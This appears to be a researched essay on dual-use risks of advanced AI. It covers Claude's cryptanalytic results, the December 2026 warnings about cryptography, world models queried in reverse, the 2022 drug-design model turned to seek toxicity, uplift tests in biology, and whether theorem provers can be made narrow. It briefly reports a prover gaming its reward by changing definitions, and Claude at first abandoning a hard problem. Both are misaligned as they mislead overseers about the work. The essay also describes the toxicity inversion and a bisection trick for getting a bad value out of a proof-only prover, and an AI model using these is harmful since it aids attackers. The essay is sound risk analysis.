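One step of the older attack on seven-round AES had to look up all 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Claude found a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. Similarly, a person looking for anagrams of "listen" can sort its letters into "eilnst" and look that up in a list that sorts every word's letters the same way, instead of looking up all 720 orderings. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude also found other savings, and the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how one measures the running time.

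Nobody will ever run this attack, because the attacker must get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key. At a billion messages a second, this would take nearly 100,000 times the age of the universe. The attack also targets a weakened cipher that nobody uses.

How Claude found the attack may matter more for misuse than the attack itself. In its first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. A researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and Claude then rewrote its working setup to search for new ideas. After it turned to the seven-round version, it needed only three substantive prompts over three days, all of which urged it to stick with the hard problem and contained no cryptography.

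Anthropic also reports preliminary attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the new attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ encrypted blocks, or about 17 gigabytes of data.

| Target | Earlier attack | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, smallest size of a scheme not yet in use | $2^{64}$ operations | $2^{38}$ operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | $2^{105}$ chosen messages | Same number of messages, 200–800 times less work |
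| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ message pairs, $2^{86}$ work | Under $2^{30}$ messages, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over $2^{70}$ message pairs, $2^{90}$ decryptions | Practical key recovery |

### Finding an attack and knowing that it works

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the HAWK result much more important than the AES one. HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very probably won't. Green's main worry was that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined tools that specialists already knew, more thoroughly than any specialist had, and he expects AI attackers to do well at exactly this kind of work. He saw the AES result as a modest improvement on an attack from 2013. Nobody can run either version of that attack, so it isn't certain that the speedup on paper would hold in practice.

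Green also expects AI to have more success against public-key cryptography than against symmetric ciphers such as AES. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy, which leaves attackers little structure to exploit. Public-key methods, including Diffie–Hellman and HAWK, need a problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the owner of the key. Only a handful of known problems fit, and they have a lot of structure. Green thinks too few people have studied these problems, even the old ones, for anyone to be sure that no good attack remains.

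His other main point is that checking has become the bottleneck. Models produce real results, but they are even better at producing results that only look real. This hardly matters with HAWK, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack, however, had to be checked by reasoning. Claude devised it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

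The difficulty of telling real attacks from plausible ones may protect the public a little for a while. A criminal with a stolen model might get twenty plausible attacks and have no idea which of them work. But this gives the least protection against the most dangerous attacks, because an attack that is practical enough to do harm is usually practical enough to test. The attacker picks a random key, runs the attack and checks whether it recovers the key. Only attacks too slow to run need a month of expert reading, and those do no immediate damage.

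A proof checker can reduce how much of a model's argument people have to read. If the model writes the argument in Lean, the kernel can confirm every step, whether the argument is an attack or a safety proof. Green agrees that such proofs help, but adds that experts still have to check whether the theorem means what people think it means. This limitation therefore applies to attackers' and defenders' proofs alike.

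### New lattice theorems

Around the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, together with proofs in Lean. NIST's main post-quantum standards are based on lattice problems, and rumours spread before publication that Anthropic had broken the internet's encryption. Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) includes a November 30 WIRED post meant to calm those rumours. WIRED expected the research to affect systems that could power post-quantum cryptography, not the encryption in wide use today.

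The computer scientist Richard DeMillo objected to news coverage that described the papers as cracking advanced encryption. He says in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that an asymptotic improvement does not imply a practical ability to break codes. An asymptotic result describes how the computation a method needs grows as the problem gets larger. It may be a poor guide to how the method performs at the sizes people use.

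A new method can be faster for large $n$ and still be impractical, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best old method for a lattice problem in $n$ dimensions takes $2^{0.30n}$ steps, and a new one takes $2^{60} \times 2^{0.25n}$. The new method is faster only when $n$ is above 1200. At $n = 1000$, the old method takes $2^{300}$ steps and the new one $2^{310}$, about a thousand times as many. At $n = 2000$, the new method is about a trillion times faster, but it still takes $2^{560}$ steps, which is too many for anyone to run.

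Such a result can still be a warning. Someone may later shrink the factor of $2^{60}$, and one unexpected idea about a problem may be followed by another. The HAWK attack is also exponential, yet it became practical for the smallest key size.

DeMillo's second objection is that a formally correct Lean theorem may not match every claim in the published papers, and the post links to a document in Anthropic's repository on where they differ. A reader can trust the Lean theorems without trusting Claude, but has to compare them with the papers before trusting the papers. Neither the theorems nor the papers contain a working attack on a deployed system.

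### The warnings of December 2026

When Anthropic published the HAWK and AES attacks in July, it released the papers, code for the HAWK attack, and the reasoning that led Claude to its main idea about AES. It could do so because no system in use was at risk. It also said that researchers should start thinking about what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. Just over four months later, the US government was warning about discoveries that affect cryptography in current use.

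On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, which gives two reasons: the familiar concern about quantum computers, and a new concern that leading AI companies had privately reported recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. These discoveries needed only AI, not the quantum computers that governments and companies had been preparing for over many years.

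The announcements varied considerably in tone. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports a separate joint statement that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The same day, eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had been briefed, that the matter was a big deal and that it could not yet share all the details.

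Prince also advised organisations to assume that they need to replace anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two public-key methods that protect web traffic and online banking. This advice doesn't identify the weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, described the algorithms concerned only as being in current use. He called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

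On Saturday, December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, not in programming errors, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had promptly told the government and then consulted it on what to disclose and when.

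The statement leaves out nearly everything an attacker would want. It names no algorithm and gives no figure for how much easier an attack has become. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. Constantin's report of December 6, the latest on the matter, adds no technical detail. Unlike with HAWK, outsiders cannot check the claims and have to rely on the word of two companies and two governments.

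The companies also tightened security around their most capable models, because securing a written description of an attack achieves little if a thief can steal the model that found it and use it to find the attack again. They are adding safeguards to keep both their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Rivals can also learn from the public statements. Claude at first made no progress on AES because it treated the problem as hopeless, and it began to make progress after someone told it to try properly. Every rival laboratory and intelligence service now knows that an AI can find a weakness in some of the cryptography in daily use, and that two companies found weaknesses independently. That could justify a search that might otherwise have looked like a waste of money. Silence would also have had a drawback, because few organisations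 replace their encryption without being told why it is urgent.

Some critics would prefer that companies not run such tests, since a test can produce the attack that people fear. In response, the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies add that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The argument is strong if rivals are close behind, because the tests then give defenders time they would otherwise lose. It is weaker if a rival could reach the same result sooner by stealing the model than by building one.

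Both companies intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Patching a parser stops the old attack immediately, but a new encryption algorithm protects only the messages that people send after adopting it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can.

The new standards also rest on hardness assumptions, most of which have had less scrutiny than the old ones. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system around it. Engineers can then replace a broken algorithm quickly and prove the new version correct under a different assumption. An AI prover would make that second proof much less work than it used to be.

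## Formal world models and weapons design

Guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model, such as a mathematical description of a chemical plant. The same model that helps engineers find safe actions can help an attacker find the most damaging ones, even if the plant's software has no bugs and its encryption is sound.

### Reversing the query

A policy is a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far. Let $H_W(\pi)$ be the probability of harm, according to the world model $W$, when a system follows the policy $\pi$. The defender sets a limit $\varepsilon$, and the verifier has to show that

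$$H_W(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every allowed policy } \pi.$$

A misuser wants the policy that makes harm most likely, whether or not anyone allows it:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} H_W(\pi).$$

A developer checking that a policy is safe and a misuser searching for a harmful one can use the same world model and the same definition of harm. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the verifier takes a policy and a world model and computes or estimates a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The definition doesn't restrict the verifier to policies that someone intends to use, so a misuser can try one bad policy after another and keep the one with the highest probability of harm.

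The example of a water tank shows what this is worth to each side. A pump fills the tank, and a controller closes the inlet valve when the water reaches a set level. The valve sometimes sticks, and the higher the set level, the less time the operator has to stop the pump by hand before the tank overflows. An overflow only floods the yard, so the operator accepts up to a 1 percent chance of one per filling.

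| Policy | True chance of overflow | Bound from a coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve at 80 percent full | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Close it at 90 percent | 0.4% | 10% |
| Close it at 98 percent | 7% | 10% |

With an exact model, the operator can approve the first two policies and choose the second, which stores an eighth more water. The same model also shows that the third policy is the most likely to flood the yard.

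The coarse model records only whether the valve closes below or above 85 percent, so it can't distinguish the second policy from the third. Its bound has to hold for both, and is 10 percent. The operator must therefore reject a good policy. The misuser is also worse off, because they can no longer easily tell which policy is worst. Picking one of the two at random gives an average overflow chance of 3.7 percent, compared with 7 percent with the exact model and 2.5 percent with no model. The coarse model therefore provides about a quarter of the exact model's advantage.

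That calculation assumes the misuser cannot experiment. Someone with a similar tank could fill it 50 times under each policy. The chance of at least one overflow would be 97 percent under the third policy and 18 percent under the second. Such a person may need only a coarse model that shortens the list of candidates.

### How much precision a guarantee needs

A world model that overestimates harm, as guaranteed safe AI recommends, can still be useful for attacks. The coarse model in the tank example hid something only because it merged two policies, not because its figures were high. If a cautious model multiplies every true chance by 1.4, the three policies come out at 0.14, 0.56 and 9.8 percent. The operator can still approve the first two, and the misuser still finds the third immediately.

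How much a model can be blurred and still support a guarantee depends on how far the good policies' risks are below the limit. With a limit of 1 percent, a model can overstate the first policy's risk by a factor of ten, or the second's by a factor of 2.5, before the operator has to reject that policy. The operator doesn't need precise figures above the limit, so a model that reported them all as "over 1 percent" would be just as useful for approving policies as the exact one.

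With only three policies, such a model would still reveal the worst one. But if ten thousand policies were over the limit and only ten of them were almost certain to cause an overflow, a misuser choosing among the ten thousand at random would have a one in a thousand chance of picking one of the ten. This protection requires that users cannot change the limit. Anyone who can change it can ask whether a policy's risk is below 50 percent, then below 25 or 75, and ten such answers narrow the figure down to about a tenth of a percentage point. The builders probably also need a more exact model to show that the blurred one never understates the danger, and a thief may be able to steal that model instead.

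Dalrymple and colleagues allow such models, since they don't require a world model to be complete or its predictions to be precise. For a plant with a known operating range, engineers could model that range in detail and have the verifier reject everything outside it.

This is much harder for one of their own examples, an AI that screens orders for DNA and similar molecules. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin and accept those that could benefit health. Customers keep ordering new sequences, so nobody can define the safe range in advance, and helpful and harmful molecules can be closely related. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) mentions medicines for a muscle disease that work by the same mechanism as nerve agents. A coarse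 model would reject many useful orders, but if the query were reversed, a precise one would rank molecules by how much harm they could do.

Developers of general-purpose models already have a version of this problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It still blocked dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. These safeguards are chatbot filters and involve no formal proofs, but they show how much legitimate work a coarse boundary can exclude.

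The closest measurement of how much accuracy is lost through blurring comes from chemistry. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, trained neural networks to predict a harmless property of molecules, how much more readily they dissolve in an oily liquid than in water. They treated the molecules with the highest values as dangerous and tried to spoil the predictions for those alone. Leaving these molecules out of the training data achieved little unless they made up most of it, because the network extrapolated from the rest. Replacing them with similar molecules, so that the network learned the right values for the wrong structures, worked better. When a tenth of the data was sensitive, the strongest version of this method destroyed the network's ability to rank the sensitive molecules and reduced its accuracy on the others by 12 percent.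 When half was sensitive, the corresponding losses were 77 and 38 percent.

Blurring therefore sacrifices fairly little when the danger is confined to a small part of the subject. But this kind of blurring would ruin a safety guarantee, because a conservative world model must never understate harm. It pulls extreme predictions towards the average, so a very toxic molecule would look moderately toxic. Campbell and colleagues point out that chemists need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid making harmful compounds by accident.

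Defenders may also need more accuracy than attackers do. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with a probability of at most 1 percent at each step, a result proved in the model over 50 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent. No regulator would license a plant on those terms, but a criminal might be happy with a plan that has a 60 percent chance of working, especially if they would lose little by failing and could try again.

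### Specifications of forbidden outcomes

Some specifications, such as the requirement that a tank not overflow, give an attacker no useful information. But Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety, and they call for precise formal models of "desirable and unacceptable outcomes". Someone would have to write down which sequences are unacceptable, and that list could help an attacker.

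A list of known agents would add little to what is already public. The Chemical Weapons Convention has published schedules of controlled chemicals, which Campbell and colleagues suggest as a baseline for deciding which data are sensitive. But a list can't cover agents that nobody has made yet. A rule that covers them has to capture what makes a molecule dangerous, and anyone who has the rule can run candidates through it and keep the ones it flags as dangerous. The same thing happened with software bugs, where a precise specification let people searching for attacks check whether they had found one.

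A detailed specification is hazardous if it lets people recognise dangers they didn't already know about. Its writers can reduce the hazard by forbidding whole families of substances, but this would reject more legitimate orders. They could also keep the specification secret, but then the public could not scrutinise it, and Dalrymple and colleagues count such scrutiny among the main benefits of their approach. Secrecy would also be incomplete, since every refused order reveals a little about the specification.

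### A drug-design model with its objective reversed

The best-known case of reversing a scientific model dates from 2022. A Swiss arms-control conference had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about how such software might be misused, which its researchers had never considered. Their software normally rewards molecules that should work as medicines and penalises those it predicts to be toxic. To prepare for the talk, they changed it to reward toxicity, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

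In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included a known nerve agent, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The researchers did not make any of them. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result as a warning and left out the details of the method.

The study measured how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates it would then produce. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, points out that the study did not establish the toxicity of the new structures, since nobody synthesised or tested them. The review identifies the hazard as how easily the software can be redirected, because methods for generating molecules are "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".

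The study also used statistical predictions of toxicity, with no proved limit on their errors, rather than a formal world model. A world model of the guaranteed safe kind would provide an upper bound on the harm each molecule could do, and it would have to give an unfamiliar molecule a high bound because little is known about it. Sorting molecules by that bound would therefore mix the dangerous ones with many that are only poorly understood. Reversing such a model to find harmful molecules could thus be less productive than reversing an ordinary predictor, at least until better data tightened the bounds, which defenders also want.

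*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, describes what followed. The Swiss government laboratory behind the conference reviewed the paper before submission. The authors had already censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers removed further details. Ekins then heard from the White House and the FBI and spoke at a workshop of the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. In 2023 the four authors issued ten recommendations, such as controlling access to models through an online interface and keeping a human involved in their use. Near the end of the slides, Ekins asks whether the work should have been done at all.

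### Tests of what models add

Turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes a lot more work, much of it in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether general-purpose language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

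Only 4 of 77 people with the models (5.2 percent) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The group with the models got further on average and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean they lowered it, to 2.62.

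This is good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had expected roughly 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved a lot since. The trial measured how well beginners could carry out a chatbot's advice by hand. It did not involve a formal world model, and a better ranking of molecules would not have helped much with the manual work.

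In its September 2026 summary of the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second.

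Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

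MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that these judgements depend on tests that take a lot of human work. The threshold for novel weapons has also changed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the revised version. The CB-2 tests try to measure whether an AI can stand in for an expert or greatly speed one up. They don't establish what an expert could do with a verified model of biology, and an AI that falls short of CB-2 on its own might be more useful to someone who had such a model.

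Safeguards strongly affect who can use these abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for biomedical research. In an Associated Press story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026), the company said it had stopped misuse that could have supported biological weapons.

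### Materials, skill and testing

Von Csefalvay agreed that anyone in the field could have reversed a toxicity model, but thought the result hardly mattered. Predicting that a molecule is toxic doesn't show that anyone can make it at a reasonable cost. Many promising drugs fail in testing, and there is no reason to expect candidate weapons to do better. A weapon also needs practical properties that toxicity models don't predict. The known agents are already lethal enough that an attacker has little reason to want a new one. Von Csefalvay worried more that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hinder honest chemists without stopping determined states.

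Campbell and colleagues describe chemical weapons development as a chain of barriers, from design through manufacture and testing to use, all of which an attacker must get past. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five barriers and that a small group has an independent one in ten chance of getting past each. Its overall chance is one in 100,000. A perfect design tool makes the design step certain to succeed, which raises the overall chance to 10 in 100,000. An assistant that doubles the chance at every step raises it to 32 in 100,000, more than three times the chance with the design tool. On these numbers, a general-purpose model that is fairly good at everything is a bigger worry than a world model that helps only with design, however well it does so.

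Some of the barriers may also be getting lower. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 article on reviewing biological AI models, reports that specialised AI can increasingly predict how a biological change will behave, which researchers used to find out by trial and error in the laboratory. This is the most direct reply to the point about testing, and it applies more strongly to a formal world model, which is meant to replace dangerous experiments with calculation. Predictions can still be wrong, so an attacker who skips the tests takes a risk.

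*Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, argues that AI reduces the need for advanced training by automating expert work such as the design of experiments. The trial with 153 novices is evidence against a large effect of that kind in 2025. Anthropic's more recent judgement that its models have CB-1 capabilities is evidence for such an effect, but it rests on the company's own tests rather than a comparable trial. King's College London reports that Urbina and co-authors warned that many companies synthesise molecules to order and that few checks would stop them from making a new toxic one. Better screening of orders would make such molecules harder to obtain without restricting any model.

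The argument that old weapons are good enough is strongest for a group that simply wants to kill people, and less convincing for a state that wants to evade detection or existing treatments. Von Csefalvay concedes that an agent that could evade them would interest attackers, but wrote in 2022 that the models of the time did not help to find one. The CB-2 threshold concerns whether models still can't help with this.

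The objection is much weaker for world models of things that already exist. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to protect water supplies, power grids, dams and nuclear plants with guarantees of this kind, and each guarantee would need a model of how the installation can fail. An attacker who reverses such a model doesn't have to make or buy anything dangerous, because the hazard is already on the site. The attacker would still need access to the controls. Knowing that the third policy is the worst for the tank doesn't help someone who can't change the level at which the valve closes.

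## Whether a theorem prover can be made useless for anything else

A thief would have little use for a prover that could only prove theorems. People call such a prover "narrow", but the word can mean three things. The prover's output may be narrow, so that it returns only proofs. Its knowledge may be narrow, for example because it never learned to write exploits or make toxins. Or its ability may be narrow, so that it reasons well about formal proofs and badly about everything else.

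The software around a theorem prover is usually what limits its output. A small program accepts a formal statement and returns either a proof that the kernel has checked or an error message. Users can't ask it for advice about nerve agents, but a thief who has the weights can run them without that program. Narrow knowledge and ability reduce the danger from theft only if they are properties of the weights themselves and persist when the thief trains the model further.

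Even without a theft, proof-only output leaves room for misuse. A user with the faulty parser from earlier could ask for a proof that some accepted length is too long:

$$\exists n \in \{0, \dots, 255\}:\quad n \le 64 \ \text{ and } \ n > 63.$$

The obvious proof uses 64 as its example, and that is the length to attack. The developer could refuse requests to prove that a bad length exists, but the user could then ask for safety proofs that cover only some of the lengths, halving the range each time. If the prover reliably proves true statements, eight such requests are enough to find the one bad length among 256.

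### How developers train a prover

Specialised provers mostly begin as general language models, because of the way reinforcement learning works. In a common version, the model writes a group of attempted proofs of the same statement, and the checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

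$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so the successful attempts get +0.875 and the others −0.125. Nobody has to write a model solution, so developers can train on any statement that they can express formally.

If all 16 attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets at least one success in 81 percent of its groups, compared with 1.6 percent for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. A network with random weights would practically never write a valid Lean proof, so developers start from a model that can already do a good deal of mathematics and programming.

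AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, followed this pattern. It combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the company's method for learning chess and Go through self-play, and used Lean's check of each proof as the reward. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its provers in a similar way. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 began as a general DeepSeek model, which was trained further on mathematics and code and then on Lean.

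DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits a theorem into smaller goals before proving it. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, object that its training rewarded only whether the final Lean code succeeded. They think this taught the model to rely on automatic tactics instead of looking for the idea behind a problem. In mid-2025 the best formal provers solved less than 8 percent of PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved over 80 percent in ordinary language.

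Developers who train models only for Lean still use broad material. The training data for the base model in *ProofOptimizer* (2025) included formal proofs, Lean code from GitHub, mathematics problems in ordinary language, and translations between ordinary language and Lean.

The reward also has to come from a complete check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover whose success rate rose sharply around the 80th training step. The training software checked the syntax and the wording of the theorem but let the model change the definitions around it. In a later test of that version, 1,003 of 1,024 proofs passed the syntax check, but only 286 passed a stricter one.

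### General models take the lead

A practical weakness of specialised provers in 2025 was that they only proved individual theorems. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an engineer at the formal methods company tried a few from recent papers while formalising a theory of concurrent programs, and none really helped. Much of the work was choosing definitions, breaking up large claims and finding out why something had failed. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could do all of this with supervision. It completed about half of the plan, though probably more slowly than the engineer would have by hand.

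Specialised provers were still far ahead of general models on benchmarks in March 2026. Wang and colleagues found that, with 32 attempts per problem, Gemini 3 Pro solved 1.2 percent of PutnamBench and their own prover solved 28.9 percent. They concluded that skill at formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability.

That conclusion held for about seven months. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) solved 669 of the 672 problems using the commercial version of Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. The public leaderboard already had a perfect score.

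| System | Type | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion parameters (2025) | Specialised | 7.1%, 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Specialised | 13.0%, 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) | Specialised | 87.9%, up to ten chip-days per problem |
| Gemini 3 Pro (tested March 2026) | General | 1.2%, 32 attempts |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover (March 2026) | Specialised | 41.5%, 118 attempts |
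| Leanstral 1.5 (July 2026) | Specialised | 87.4%, 8 long attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver (October 2026) | General | 99.6%, one run |

These figures come from studies with very different computing budgets, so small gaps between them mean little. The rise from 1.2 to 99.6 percent reflects both a better model and EasyProver, the program that Ganguly and colleagues built around Fable 5. EasyProver lets the model hand parts of a problem to copies of itself, each with its own workspace, and try many proof steps at once. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. The researchers did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so nobody knows how much of the score is due to EasyProver.

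The change was just as large for software. NTP4VC is a set of 600 verification conditions, statements like the parser's "$n \le 64$ implies $n \le 63$" that someone has to settle before calling a program correct. In an earlier study, with eight attempts each, general models proved at most 1.67 percent of them and specialised provers at most 3 percent. EasyProver settled 597, proving 588 and showing that 9 were false. It did less well on harder material. Ganguly and colleagues generated new statements about Rust programs, and EasyProver proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 within half an hour each.

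In systems like EasyProver, the proving skill is mostly in a general model, and the part specific to proofs is ordinary software. Aleph, a commercial prover, is built the same way. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes it as a layer that plans and coordinates the work and can run on different reasoning models. Anyone who steals the weights behind such a prover therefore gets a general model.

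### What proof training does to other skills

A developer who wants a narrow prover might hope that enough training on proofs will crowd everything else out. A few studies have compared a prover with a general model of the same origin:

| Prover and general model | Test | General model | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 7B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH, competition problems | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Same pair | AIME 2024, harder problems | 16.7% | 11.0% |
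| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B, Qwen3-32B | Calling software tools | 89.4% | Near zero |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, LongCat-Flash-Thinking | LiveCodeBench, programming | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Same pair | GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 80.5% | 79.2% |

Liang and colleagues, who tested the Kimina model, attribute the loss to rewarding only accepted proofs. They may be right, but they compared only the finished prover with its starting point, so their test can't show this. The LongCat developers mixed general material into the training, which probably explains why their prover lost so little. Their prover even improved slightly on one set of hard mathematics problems.

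Some of the losses look like lost flexibility. *Construction-Verification* (2026) found that specialised provers matched or beat general models at standard theorem proving but did much worse at designing algorithms. The specialised provers often failed to follow an instruction to define a data structure first and tried to solve the whole task inside a single theorem.

The gains so far are mostly on tasks similar to the training tasks. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trained a model to write Rust code together with its proof, and tested it on programming tasks from a different collection. The model solved 25 percent at the first attempt, compared with 11 percent for a simpler training method. But these tasks also required verified code, so we can't tell from the result whether the model had become better at ordinary programming.

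Reinforcement learning on mathematics in ordinary language has been studied more, with mixed results. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that this training carries over to other tasks much better than training on worked solutions, which often causes forgetting. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found limited gains outside mathematics, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A developer therefore can't predict the side effects from the training data alone.

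Cheng and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's methods before and after training, collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions each time. Only 12.7 percent of the later answers used an approach that was missing from the earlier answers to the same question. Training had mostly made the model choose some of its existing methods more often. In mathematics, training usually produced a model that solved more problems than before at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. An attacker who can test each candidate automatically doesn't need the first one to work, and might be better off with the model from before the training.

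No controlled experiment seems to have measured whether training on formal proofs makes a model better at finding bugs in ordinary code. Such an experiment would train two copies of one base model, one on proofs and the other for equally long on something else, then have both search the same programs. The nearest result comes from Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), which describes a prover trained mainly on mathematics, with weights that anyone can download. For 57 collections of Rust code, the prover generated properties that the programs ought to have, tried to prove them, and tried to disprove any it could not prove. It flagged 47 violations, of which 11 were real bugs and 5 were new. Mistral gives no figures for the model before its proof training, so its ability to find the 11 bugs may come more from the base model than from the proofs.

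How much a thief saves by starting from a stolen prover depends mainly on which model it was built from. Goedel-Prover-V2 was built from Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download for free, so a thief who wanted a general assistant would do better to start from Qwen. But stealing a prover built on an unreleased frontier model saves the thief the cost of building that model, even if the proof training has made the prover worse at other tasks.

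### Restoring what proof training removed

The largest loss in the table is in Goedel-Prover-V2's ability to call tools, which means sending correctly formatted requests to other software. After the developers trained Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the model almost never produced a valid request even when told to, so on this test it was about as narrow as a developer could want.

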